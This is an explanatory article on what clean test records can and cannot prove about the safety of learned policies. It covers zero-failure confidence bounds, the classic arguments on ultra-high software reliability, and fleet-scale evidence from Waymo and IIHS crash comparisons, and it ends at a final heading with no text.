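# What failure-free testing can and cannot show about the safety of learned policies

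## What a clean test record is and what is inferred from it

In control engineering and artificial intelligence, a policy is a rule that chooses a system's next action based on what the system currently observes. A learned policy comes from training, on examples or by trial and error, rather than being written by hand. Such policies now drive cars and trucks and move robot arms. An engineer can read the code of a hand-written controller and argue from it that the brakes will come on in time. The numbers inside a trained neural network can't be read this way, and the buyer of a policy may never see them. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) describes vendors who protect their intellectual property by delivering a policy as a sealed program or a remote service that accepts observations and returns actions. The buyer can then only run the policy many times and count its failures. A count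 of zero is called a clean, or failure-free, test record.

Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks in the southern United States, reported 250,000 driverless miles by January 2026 and no collisions that it attributed to its driving system. It called this a perfect safety record. Records from robotics laboratories are usually far shorter. For example, the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a team at the Toyota Research Institute that runs each policy 50 times per task on hardware and 200 times in simulation. Developers and regulators infer from records like these that a policy will seldom fail in future service.

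### Episodes, failures and rates

A test record counts episodes. An episode is one self-contained occasion on which the system must act correctly, such as a trip, a task or a single call on an emergency system (engineers who build protection systems say "demand"). Counting failures also requires a definition of failure. A definition based only on safety would pass a policy that ends every episode immediately, which breaks no safety rule but does nothing useful. GS and colleagues therefore count an episode as failed if the policy misses the client's goal, or if its safety violations over the whole episode add up to more than an agreed budget. An assessor who cares only about safety would count only dangerous failures, and would then have to check separately that the policy did some work.

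The failure rate is the expected number of dangerous failures per hour, mile or episode of operation. The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a system called on to act fails to do so correctly. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026), rates over time suit software that runs continuously, as in telecommunications, while safety-critical decisions need a probability per decision. For equipment that sits idle until an emergency, one can compute the probability of failure on demand from the failure rate. The formula in *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, multiplies the rate of dangerous failures by the interval between proof tests and halves the result. If a shutdown valve fails unnoticed once in 100 years on average and is tested every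 year, it has a 0.5% chance of being out of order when an emergency comes. The formula holds only where demands occur at most once a year.

A valve fails because it wears. Software does not wear, and a policy that mishandles a situation will often mishandle it every time. Here the chance lies mostly in which situation comes next. The operational profile is the mix of situations a system meets in use, with their frequencies. If situation $s$ makes up a share $q(s)$ of all episodes, and the policy fails in it with probability $f(s)$, then the probability of failure in a randomly drawn episode is

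$$p=\sum_s q(s)\,f(s).$$

The same policy therefore has one $p$ on a dry motorway and another in a city at night, although nothing inside it has changed.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that each episode fails with the same probability $p$, whatever happened in the others. One episode passes with probability $1-p$, and $n$ episodes in a row pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is large, a long clean run takes remarkable luck. The assessor picks a level of luck too small to rely on, by custom 5%, and solves for the $p$ that would make the clean record exactly that unlikely:

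$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, and so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After $n$ trials without a failure, $3/n$ is an upper 95% confidence bound on the probability of failure $p$, because any larger $p$ would have produced the clean record less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For short tests the exact expression is better. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) uses it to get bounds of 13.9% after 20 clean robot trials and 5.8% after 50.

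The rule of three has a long history in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) addressed it to surgeons who were reporting no deaths in their series of keyhole operations. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses an older example, a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that 167 patients had received without a serious reaction. The rule puts the risk at no more than 1.8%, but the old agent's known risk was 0.15%. An equally risky new agent would have produced a clean series of 167 about 78% of the time, so the report gave doctors almost no reason to think the new agent was safer.

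If a learned policy passes 1,000 episodes without a failure, the upper bound on its failure probability is 0.3%. The test has not excluded a failure probability of 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures a day in a fleet that runs a million episodes a day. Exposure on this scale is realistic. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) reports over 4 million driverless miles a week, which is more than half a million a day.

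The 3,000 is a ceiling, and the policy may be much better than that. Suppose its true failure probability is 1 in 10,000. It then passes the test about 90% of the time, since $0.9999^{1000}\approx 0.905$, and it fails about 100 times a day in the fleet. The same calculation for other values gives:

| True probability of failure per episode | Chance of passing 1,000 episodes | Expected failures a day in the fleet |
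|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 10,000 |
| 3 in 1,000 | 5% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 1 |

The test is good at catching policies that fail once in a hundred episodes. It can hardly distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in a million, though the fleet would have a hundred times as many failures at the higher rate. The tester would need about 30,000 clean episodes to lower the upper bound on the failure rate to 1 in 10,000.

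GS and colleagues use the general form of the bound, the Clopper–Pearson limit, which works for any number of failures, not only zero. A single failure in the 1,000 episodes would have raised the bound from 0.30% to about 0.47%, so a clean record and a nearly clean one are statistically similar.

For vehicles, assessors often treat each mile as an episode, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) does. Under this assumption, Aurora's 250,000 miles support an upper bound of about one attributed collision per 83,000 miles.

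### What 95% confidence means

The 5% in the derivation is the chance of a clean record if the policy's failure rate equals the bound. It is easy to misread as the chance, given a clean record, that the failure rate exceeds the bound. Zhao and colleagues distinguish the two and say their meanings differ radically, although people base decisions on both.

Suppose a developer submits a hundred policies for testing, each with a true failure probability of 0.4%. About two will pass 1,000 episodes by luck. The test will give both an upper bound of 0.3% at 95% confidence, and both bounds will be wrong. If all hundred policies had true failure probabilities below 0.3%, the same bound would be right for every policy that passed. The 95% describes the procedure's reliability over repeated tests. Whatever the true failure probability, the bound falls below it in at most 5% of them. Calculating the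 probability that a particular policy is good also requires an estimate of how good it was likely to be before the test, which Bayesian methods add.

The 95% is a confidence level, not a measure of reliability. GS and colleagues keep it separate from the reliability threshold, which is the highest probability of failure that the client will accept. They certify a policy only when the bound is no higher than this threshold. With a threshold of 5%, 59 clean episodes are enough. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the policy that passed 1,000 episodes does not qualify, because its bound is 0.30%. Raising the confidence level to 99% increases that bound only to 0.46%, so the confidence level matters much less than the number of episodes.

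The bound is not a best guess, either. Winkler and colleagues note that the value most consistent with a record of no events is zero. But a planner who needs a single estimate of the fleet's daily failures has no good reason to choose zero, and not much better reason to choose 3,000.

### The warrant

Disputes about clean records concern the step from performance in testing to performance in service, not this arithmetic. In *The Uses of Argument* (1958), the philosopher Stephen Toulmin calls the rule that licenses a step from data to a claim the warrant. He distinguishes a request for the data ("What have you got to go on?") from a request for the warrant ("How do you get there?"). For example, if the data are that Harry was born in Bermuda and the claim is that he is a British subject, the warrant is that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject.

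Hitchcock (2002), in *Toulmin's Warrants*, argues that a warrant is a general rule, not another premise alongside the data, and would allow the same inference about anyone else born in Bermuda. Verheij (2009), in *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence*, explains Toulmin's related terms. The backing is the reason to trust the warrant (here, the nationality statutes), a rebuttal is a circumstance that would set it aside (such as Harry's parents being aliens), and a qualifier such as "presumably" shows how strong the inference is.

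In the running example, the data are 1,000 clean episodes, the claim is that the policy will fail in no more than 0.3% of episodes in service, and the qualifier is "with 95% confidence". The warrant is roughly that if a policy has passed $n$ episodes of some kind, one may take its probability of failure in later episodes of that kind to be at most $3/n$. This warrant is inductive because it goes from observed cases to unobserved ones. Another 1,000 clean episodes of the same kind would add to the data and halve the bound, but they would do little to resolve doubts about whether episodes in service will be of that kind.

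The derivation backs the warrant only where its assumptions hold. There are four.

1. The system in service is the same system that the testers ran. Zhao and colleagues state their constant-rate model for a "finalised" version of a vehicle, and note that in practice manufacturers keep updating their vehicles while road testing goes on.

2. The operational profile in service matches the profile in the test. A condition from IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electronic systems, appears in the mailing-list post *IEC 61508 Committee Draft of Edition 3 published*: the test data must have the same distribution as the demands in operation.

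3. Episodes are independent, so that the outcome of one carries no information about the next once $p$ is known. In a simulator a tester can arrange this, and GS and colleagues do so by resetting to a fresh random state before every episode. Elsewhere it is harder. Robot trials may share a set-up or an operator, as *Physical AI* warns, and Salako and Muhammad call the assumption "only approximate, at best" for successive decisions within a drive. In the extreme case, where the 1,000 episodes are 20 situations that each came out the same way 50 times over, the tester has 20 results and a bound of 13.9%.

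4. Testers recognise failures when they happen. Ladkin (2016), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, asks for detailed logs with no failures and also "no masked failures". Recognition can take real work. When a safety monitor brakes a car and nothing happens, Salako and Muhammad observe, the safe outcome does not show that the braking was necessary, and an analyst has to reconstruct what the car would otherwise have done. If testers notice only half of all failures, the bound in the running example doubles to 0.6%.

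A log of 1,000 passes looks the same whether or not these assumptions hold, so support for them has to come from elsewhere. That support is usually set out in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. John Rushby, a computer scientist at SRI International, pictures the case as a tree with evidence about the system at the leaves and reasoning in the interior, which makes a clean test record one leaf. Aurora's *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) is organized in a similar way, with testing as one heading under "Ensure Proficiency" and other chapters on failing safely, continuous improvement and resilience.

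Experts have long disagreed about how much of a safety case can rest on the test record. Some hold that testing alone can never suffice for safety-critical systems, because they need more reliability than any feasible test can demonstrate, as Rushby argues in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*. Others reply that a large fleet in service can accumulate the exposure that no test programme could. Advocates of combined evidence want to start with justified confidence in the design, which a moderate number of clean episodes can then strengthen. Some engineers would base the safety claim on a guard instead of the learned policy. The guard is a simpler component that checks the policy's actions and can block or replace them.

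## The case that testing alone cannot show very low failure rates

Civil aviation requires that an airliner's critical equipment fail catastrophically less than once in $10^9$ hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous operation. In 1993 two papers argued that no feasible test could show that software meets such a target. Both concern hand-written programs, but their argument also applies to learned policies. They mostly treat a program as a sealed box and count its failures, which is all that the buyer of a learned policy can do.

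### From a clean run to the next failure

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a program that has run for $t_0$ hours without a failure and ask how much longer it is likely to run. They assume a constant failure rate $\lambda$. The time $T$ to the next failure then follows an exponential distribution:

$$P(T>t\mid\lambda)=e^{-\lambda t}.$$

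Nobody knows $\lambda$. The rule of three deals with this by putting an upper bound on it. Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, because it gives a probability for the event people care about, the next failure. The assessor starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible values of $\lambda$, and updates it on the test results. They use a Gamma distribution with parameters $a$ and $b$:

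$$p(\lambda)=\frac{b^a\lambda^{a-1}e^{-b\lambda}}{\Gamma(a)}.$$

Its average is $a/b$, so an assessor with this prior is roughly in the position of someone who has already seen $a$ failures in $b$ hours. If the test then produces $x$ failures in $t_0$ hours, the updated distribution is another Gamma, with parameters $a+x$ and $b+t_0$. A clean test leaves $a$ alone and adds $t_0$ to $b$. Averaging $e^{-\lambda t}$ over the updated distribution gives the probability of surviving another $t$ hours:

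$$R(t\mid t_0)=\left(\frac{b+t_0}{b+t_0+t}\right)^a.$$

An assessor with no prior opinion still has to choose $a$ and $b$. Shrinking both towards zero looks natural, but when the data contain no failures the result is not a proper probability distribution and predicts nothing. Littlewood and Strigini instead give every value of $\lambda$ equal weight, which amounts to setting $a=1$ and $b=0$. The formula becomes

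$$R(t\mid t_0)=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

When $t=t_0$, this probability is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has a 50% chance of running for another 1,000 without failure, a 10% chance of running for another 9,000, and about a one-in-a-million chance of running for another billion. An assessor who needs a median time to failure of $10^9$ hours therefore has to observe $10^9$ failure-free hours first.

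Littlewood and Strigini concede that this prior is "rather unrealistic", but the choice of method matters little at this scale. The rule of three also requires billions of failure-free hours, $3\times10^9$ of them, to bound the failure rate at $10^{-9}$ per hour.

### What the assessor has to believe beforehand

Assessors usually do have an opinion, for instance because they trust the developer's methods. Littlewood and Strigini therefore work backwards. Suppose the requirement is a median time to failure of $10^6$ hours and the program has passed a test of $10^3$ hours. Which priors would let the assessor conclude that the program meets the requirement? The parameters must satisfy

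$$\frac12=\left(\frac{b+10^3}{b+10^3+10^6}\right)^a.$$

One solution is $a=0.11$ and $b=837.2$. Before the test, an assessor with this prior gives the program a 46% chance of surviving a million hours, and the clean test raises that to 50%. Another solution is $a=0.5$ and $b=332{,}333$, which gives a 49.9% chance before the test. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that to believe in a million-hour program after a thousand-hour test, an assessor must have believed in it before the test.

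That is slightly too strong. The probability of surviving a million hours after the test equals the prior probability of surviving both the test and the million hours, divided by the prior probability of passing the test. If the assessor was almost sure of a pass, the division changes almost nothing, but a more doubtful assessor learns more. With $b=1$ and $a\approx0.1003$, the assessor gives the program a 50% chance of passing the test and a 25% chance of lasting a million hours, so a pass doubles the 25% to 50%. Even so, this assessor had to start with a 25% probability that the program would last a thousand times longer than the test, and that belief needs support from evidence other than the test.

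### Life testing

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked at NASA's Langley Research Center and approached the problem through life testing, in which engineers run copies of a product under operating conditions and record when they fail. Their target is a $10^{-9}$ probability of failure in a 10-hour mission. That is $10^{-10}$ per hour, ten times stricter than the aviation figure above, and it implies a mean time to failure of about $10^{10}$ hours. With $n$ copies running at once, and a new copy replacing any that fails, the first failure should come after about $10^{10}/n$ hours:

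| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{10}$ hours (1,141,550 years) |
| 10 | $10^9$ hours (114,155 years) |
| 100 | $10^8$ hours (11,415 years) |
| 10,000 | $10^6$ hours (114 years) |

A single failure would still leave the rate very uncertain, so a proper test would take even longer. Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant systems were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than 10 copies.

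### Why debugging does not close the gap

Developers usually test a program, fix the cause of each failure they find, and test again, so the program improves. A reliability growth model fits a curve to this improvement and extrapolates it, which lets developers estimate the latest version's failure rate without testing that version for long.

Butler and Finelli tried this on six programs from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, who had recorded each program's failure probability as they removed its bugs. In program A1, the probability fell from 98% per input at the start of the record to 0.08% five bugs later. The points lie near a straight line on a logarithmic scale, with each bug removed dividing the failure probability by about four. A control program that reads its inputs ten times a second handles 360,000 of them in a 10-hour mission, so a $10^{-9}$ chance of failure per mission means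 about $2.8\times10^{-15}$ per input. If the line continues, removing 23 bugs would reach that rate. The 23rd bug would appear about once in $10^{14}$ inputs, and finding it at ten inputs a second would take $3.4\times10^5$ years.

For the other five programs, the last bug takes between 45,000 and 680,000 years. These estimates are generous because they assume that a trend fitted to a few points holds over many more orders of magnitude. Even so, the extrapolated time for A1 is still about a third of the 1.14 million years needed for life testing on one unit.

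Littlewood and Strigini found the same pattern at much lower levels of reliability. They applied a growth model to failure data from the testing of a command and control system. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives the same data with the unit of time, which is seconds:

| Failures found and fixed | Total test time (s) | Estimated mean time to next failure (s) | Ratio |
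|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 60 | 12,560 | 393 | 32 |
| 80 | 20,567 | 490 | 42 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 120 | 56,485 | 896 | 63 |

Between the 40th failure and the 120th, the total test time grew almost ninefold while the mean time to failure only tripled, from about 5 minutes to 15. This happened because faults differ enormously in how often they cause failures. Testers tend to find the ones that cause frequent failures first, and removing these helps most. The remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing each one improves reliability less. Littlewood cites data that Adams collected on large IBM systems, where about a third of the faults would each cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years of running. A program can contain many such faults, and together they may cause far more failures than the target allows.

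Growth models have another weakness, which Littlewood considers more serious for safety-critical software. They assume that repairs work, at least on average. But a bad repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could be than the old one. The failure history before the last repair contains no information about whether that repair introduced such a fault. Littlewood therefore recommends treating the repaired program as a new one and counting only the failure-free running since the last repair. This rule is harsh for learned policies, because developers usually repair a policy by training it further, which can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the failure.

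Deliberately searching for failures instead of observing ordinary operation does not help either. A failing input proves that the program can fail, but *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that neither finding such an input nor searching without finding one shows whether the failure rate meets a required bound.

### Slow systems and cheap simulation

Butler and Finelli allow one exception. Suppose a system receives $K$ inputs per hour in service and each test input takes $R$ hours to run. To show that its probability of failure in a mission of $t$ hours is about $P$, the expected test time is

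$$D\approx\frac{RKt}{P}.$$

A system that rarely has to act has a small $K$, and if testers can run its inputs in quick succession, $D$ becomes manageable. With a tenth of a second per test and the same target as before, a system with ten inputs a second needs 1.14 million years of testing. A system with one input an hour needs 31.7 years, one with an input a day needs 1.32 years, and one with an input a month needs 16 days.

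Butler and Finelli did not expect this to help much. The application fixes $K$, and a flight control system needs at least ten inputs a second. Slower systems usually do more computation per input, which raises $R$. A person or program also has to decide whether each output was correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

Computers have become much faster since then. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes an automated test set-up at Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory that ran 320 tests a second on each processor core, using a control algorithm already in service. At that speed, one core can complete the 4.61 million failure-free tests needed to support a failure probability of $10^{-6}$ with 99% confidence in about four hours. The algorithm alone could have run about a million cases a second, so nearly all the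 time went on the test oracle, the program that judges whether each output is correct. Ashmore is less optimistic about real-time software whose target is a failure rate per hour. The same calculation then requires 4.61 million hours of testing, which he says is "stretching the bounds of plausibility".

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), revisiting their paper after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that cheap computing has weakened the purely statistical obstacle. More tests still do not remove doubt about whether the test harness reproduces the real conditions and whether the oracle recognises failures. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that a simulator leaves out a situation that would make the policy fail in one of every 10,000 real episodes. The assessor's expected failure probability is then at least $10^{-6}$, however many simulated episodes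 the policy passes.

The 2011 article also clarifies that Littlewood and Strigini had set no hard limit on what anyone can demonstrate, although other writers commonly credited them with one, often a probability of failure on demand of $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$. The 1993 paper does mention a British nuclear guideline under which no one could assume a figure better than $10^{-4}$ for safety-critical software, but only as an example of designing a plant so that its software need not be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini believe the limit depends on the system, on the evidence engineers can collect about it and on the confidence required. They think it would be absurd to apply one limit to both a nuclear protection system, which may consist of a few lines of code, and air traffic control, which relies on huge networks of interacting programs.

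The argument is therefore much weaker for modest targets. The software-based primary protection system of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, because the plant had other protection, including a hard-wired backup. According to Littlewood, 99% confidence in that figure takes about 4,600 failure-free demands, and 99% confidence in one failure in 10,000 takes 46,000. Engineers ran a test of about 46,000 demands. Anyone who cites the 1993 papers against a learned policy first has to state how reliable the policy needs to be.

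### The objection to probabilities for design faults

Some practitioners reject the whole calculation. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, agree that testing cannot demonstrate extreme reliability and cite both 1993 papers in support, but they deny that software has a failure rate the way a mechanical part does. Software does not corrode or suffer fatigue, and when a mechanical engineer asks for its reliability, Daniels and Tudor answer "either a '1' or a '0'".

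They mainly dispute the assumption that a program has the same chance of success every time it runs. In one of their examples, a program has a counter that overflows on the 65,536th run, so it passes 65,535 tests in a row and is then certain to fail. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without failure and crashes on 29 February 2020. They also doubt that running a million copies for an hour each is equivalent to running one copy for a million hours, since an hour's run cannot reveal a fault that takes two hours to develop.

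Littlewood pointed out in 2000 that even a deterministic program has a failure rate, because nobody knows when it will next receive an input that it mishandles.

Ladkin (2022) argues in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* that the counter and leap-year examples show a misuse of the model rather than a flaw in it, because both programs break its assumptions. The model assumes that trials are independent, but the counter carries information from one trial to the next. It also assumes that test inputs match the operational profile, but the leap-year program takes the date as an input, and the test never included the date that causes the crash.

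He is right about the mathematics, but the tester still has to know that the date matters before deciding which dates to test. Daniels and Tudor say that it is very hard to identify everything in the environment on which a program depends. It is harder still for a policy that acts on camera images, because no one can list in advance the features that might change its behaviour. If testers overlook a feature, a clean record is weaker evidence than the formula implies. On this point, the dissenters' examples strengthen the case against relying on tests alone.

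Daniels and Tudor would rely on disciplined development and on formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check a program against its specification. They point to the aviation standard DO-178B and its successor DO-178C, which specify development and verification work but set no numerical failure rate for software. They write that in nearly 30 years no airliner has been destroyed in passenger service because software developed to DO-178B failed to implement its requirements. They exclude accidents in which the software correctly implemented a dangerous requirement, and they put the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 in this group. A learned policy seldom has written requirements detailed enough for anyone to distinguish these two kinds of accident or to check the policy by proof.

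Littlewood and Strigini had objected to this approach in 1993. In their view, the standard's writers demanded a very low failure probability, admitted that no one could demonstrate it, and then accepted other evidence that was also insufficient. In *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor*, Littlewood and Strigini (2022) add that an appeal to 30 years of good service is itself an incomplete statistical argument. Anyone making it would also have to show that most of the systems met the $10^{-9}$ target and that following the standard was the reason. According to the 1993 paper, if a development method has succeeded in all $n$ of its past uses, and the assessor had no earlier opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After 20 successes in 20 uses, the next system would still have a 1 in 22 chance of falling short.

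Both sides accept that airliner software has turned out to be extremely reliable, but they disagree about what anyone could have known before it flew. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, a 2015 mailing-list discussion, Littlewood put the demonstrated failure rate of critical computer systems on aircraft such as the Airbus A320 at about $10^{-8}$ per hour, based on hundreds of millions of hours in service. He asked whether the makers of a new aircraft could show before certification that its systems had a lower failure rate than that, and answered "Probably not."

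## The case that a large fleet can supply the missing exposure

The hundreds of millions of hours behind Littlewood's figure for the A320 came from aircraft that were already carrying passengers. Driverless cars also accumulate evidence while carrying passengers, and a large fleet does so quickly. Waymo has about 4,000 robotaxis, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). They make more than 500,000 paid trips a week.

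Service is also the most realistic test, because the cars encounter situations as often as they occur in real traffic, including ones no tester would have thought to stage. It also avoids the risk that a simulator leaves something out. Waymo argues that its cars now regularly meet pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles and drivers who run red lights, and that its crash rates could not be so far below those of human drivers if its system handled such situations badly.

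Cars also have an easier target than airliners. About one person dies on American roads for every 100 million miles of driving. At 25 miles an hour, that is roughly $2.7\times10^{-7}$ deaths per hour, or 270 times the $10^{-9}$ that civil aviation allows for catastrophic failures. Researchers usually start by comparing automated cars with human drivers, though whether matching them is good enough is a separate dispute.

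### How far a fleet has to drive

The RAND Corporation study *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated the exposure that such a comparison requires. In 2013 American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet that drove $3/(1.09\times10^{-8})\approx 275$ million miles without a death would have shown, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the human one. It would need 2.75 billion miles without a death to show that it was ten times safer, and 27.5 billion to show that it was a hundred times safer.

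Any large fleet will eventually have fatal crashes, so Kalra and Paddock also worked out how precisely an assessor can estimate a death rate from a record that includes deaths. The relative error of a count of $x$ deaths is about $1.96/\sqrt{x}$ at 95% confidence. Estimating the rate to within 20% therefore requires about 96 deaths, and a fleet with the human death rate would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many.

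Proving an improvement is harder still when the improvement is small. If human drivers have a death rate of $\lambda_0$ and the fleet's true rate is $\lambda_1$, the distance needed is

$$n=\lambda_1\left(\frac{z_\alpha+z_\beta}{\lambda_0-\lambda_1}\right)^2.$$

Here $z_\alpha=1.645$ for 95% confidence, and $z_\beta$ depends on how often the test should detect a real improvement. For 80% of the time, $z_\beta=0.842$, and a fleet with 20% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers would have to drive 11 billion miles. A fleet with 5% fewer deaths per mile would have to drive 215 billion. After 5 billion miles, the test would miss the 20% improvement half the time.

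Kalra and Paddock imagined a test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, which was larger than any fleet they knew of. Google's project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles in about six years. The last column of this table gives the times at Waymo's current 4 million miles a week:

| Claim about the fleet | Miles needed | 100 test cars | 4 million miles a week |
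|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than human drivers' (no deaths seen) | 275 million | 12.5 years | 16 months |
| Ten times safer (no deaths seen) | 2.75 billion | 125 years | 13 years |
| A hundred times safer (no deaths seen) | 27.5 billion | 1,250 years | 130 years |
| Death rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 42 years |
| 20% fewer deaths than human drivers | 11 billion | 500 years | 55 years |
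| 20% fewer injuries than human drivers | 161 million | 7.3 years | 9 months |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" and called for other methods, along with pilot studies and regulations that change as evidence comes in. Their main concern was proof before release. One can accept their arithmetic and still expect a fleet to supply the proof in service, although the public then bears the risk while the evidence accumulates. Even the longest failure-free distance required in the table is less than 1% of the 3 trillion miles that Americans drive each year, so a fleet that took over 1% of the country's traffic would cover it within a year.

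The large mileages quoted for proving an improvement also assume that the improvement is small. If a fleet actually had 80% fewer deaths per mile than human drivers, 580 million miles would be enough to show that it is safer about 87% of the time, by an exact calculation, because two or fewer deaths in that distance would rule out the human rate at 95% confidence. Waymo's cars would drive that far in less than three years.

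### What Waymo's cars have recorded

Waymo's rider-only mileage, driven with no human driver on board, has grown very fast. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, covers 7.14 million miles through October 2023. By September 2025 the total was over 127 million, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). Waymo's latest figures, published in September 2026, cover 271.3 million miles through June in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

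Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places. It publishes the differences and the percentages, from which one can recover approximate counts:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected from human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
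| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |

These reductions are too large to be explained by chance. If the human figures are exact, the 95% confidence interval is about 79% to 85% for the reduction in injury crashes and 85% to 99% for the reduction in serious crashes, which is less certain because it depends on three events. Results for single cities can look more impressive than they are. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, where human drivers would have had about two, but a fleet no better than human drivers would also have had none about 15% of the time.

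The benefit also varies by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, against an expected 169, a reduction of only 48%.

The human figures are also estimates, and they depend on several choices. Waymo starts from police records for the counties where it operates and leaves out freeways, where it has driven too few miles for a comparison. It gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, since crash rates are higher in dense areas. For injury crashes, it also adjusts for the 32% that, by a federal estimate, are not reported to the police. Waymo says no perfect comparison is possible with current data.

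Critics quoted by Infobae object that average human drivers include people in old cars, so the comparison may largely measure the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo points to a study it conducted with the reinsurer Swiss Re, which covered insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Vehicle age therefore seems to explain little of the difference, though this study is not independent of Waymo either. Another critic, the safety researcher Philip Koopman, says that aggregate dashboards can serve as public relations and play down unusual cases. A policy can have a low average crash rate and still handle some rare situation very badly.

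### An outside count

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a separate comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by American insurers. It uses the crash reports that federal rules require from operators of driverless cars. These reports include scrapes that a human driver would never report to the police, while the records for human drivers contain only reported crashes.

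To make the two comparable, Teoh and colleagues read each incident's written account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it. They accepted a judgement when two of the three reviewers agreed and discussed the remaining cases. They removed duplicates and kept only crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, which left 736 from July 2021 to December 2024. They classed 159 of these as reportable or possibly reportable, and 64 of the 159 involved Waymo cars with no driver on board.

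Those cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers over 222 billion miles in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Counting the doubtful cases against Waymo made this estimate more conservative.

The results differed greatly between cities. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin. The Austin figure comes from two crashes in 555,000 miles, where human drivers would have had 1.9, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles there and reports 84% fewer injury crashes. The two studies count different events, but the later result is based on nearly forty times as many miles.

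Driving more miles will not resolve the disagreement over the human crash rate in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS put it at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's benchmark is 6.71. The IIHS averaged over an urban area that includes Oakland, whereas Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the streets its cars use and added unreported crashes. The choice of benchmark therefore matters far more than the statistical error. Waymo's own count for the city is 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, which is still below both benchmarks and about half of the lower one.

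Empty cars lower Waymo's injury rate without making the driving any better. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. Of the 64 crashes, 31 happened with nobody in the Waymo car, and 25 of those caused only property damage, compared with 18 of the 33 crashes with people in the Waymo car. Empty cars cannot explain the whole reduction in injury crashes, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and airbag crashes also fell by 82%.

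Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not hold for other companies or for places where Waymo has not operated. They could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors, which publish few or no mileage figures. They also think that reading every crash report will be unsustainable as fleets grow. A fleet's exposure is useful as public evidence only if outsiders can count both the miles and the failures, and at present Waymo supplies its own mileage figures.

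### What 271 million miles can show about deaths

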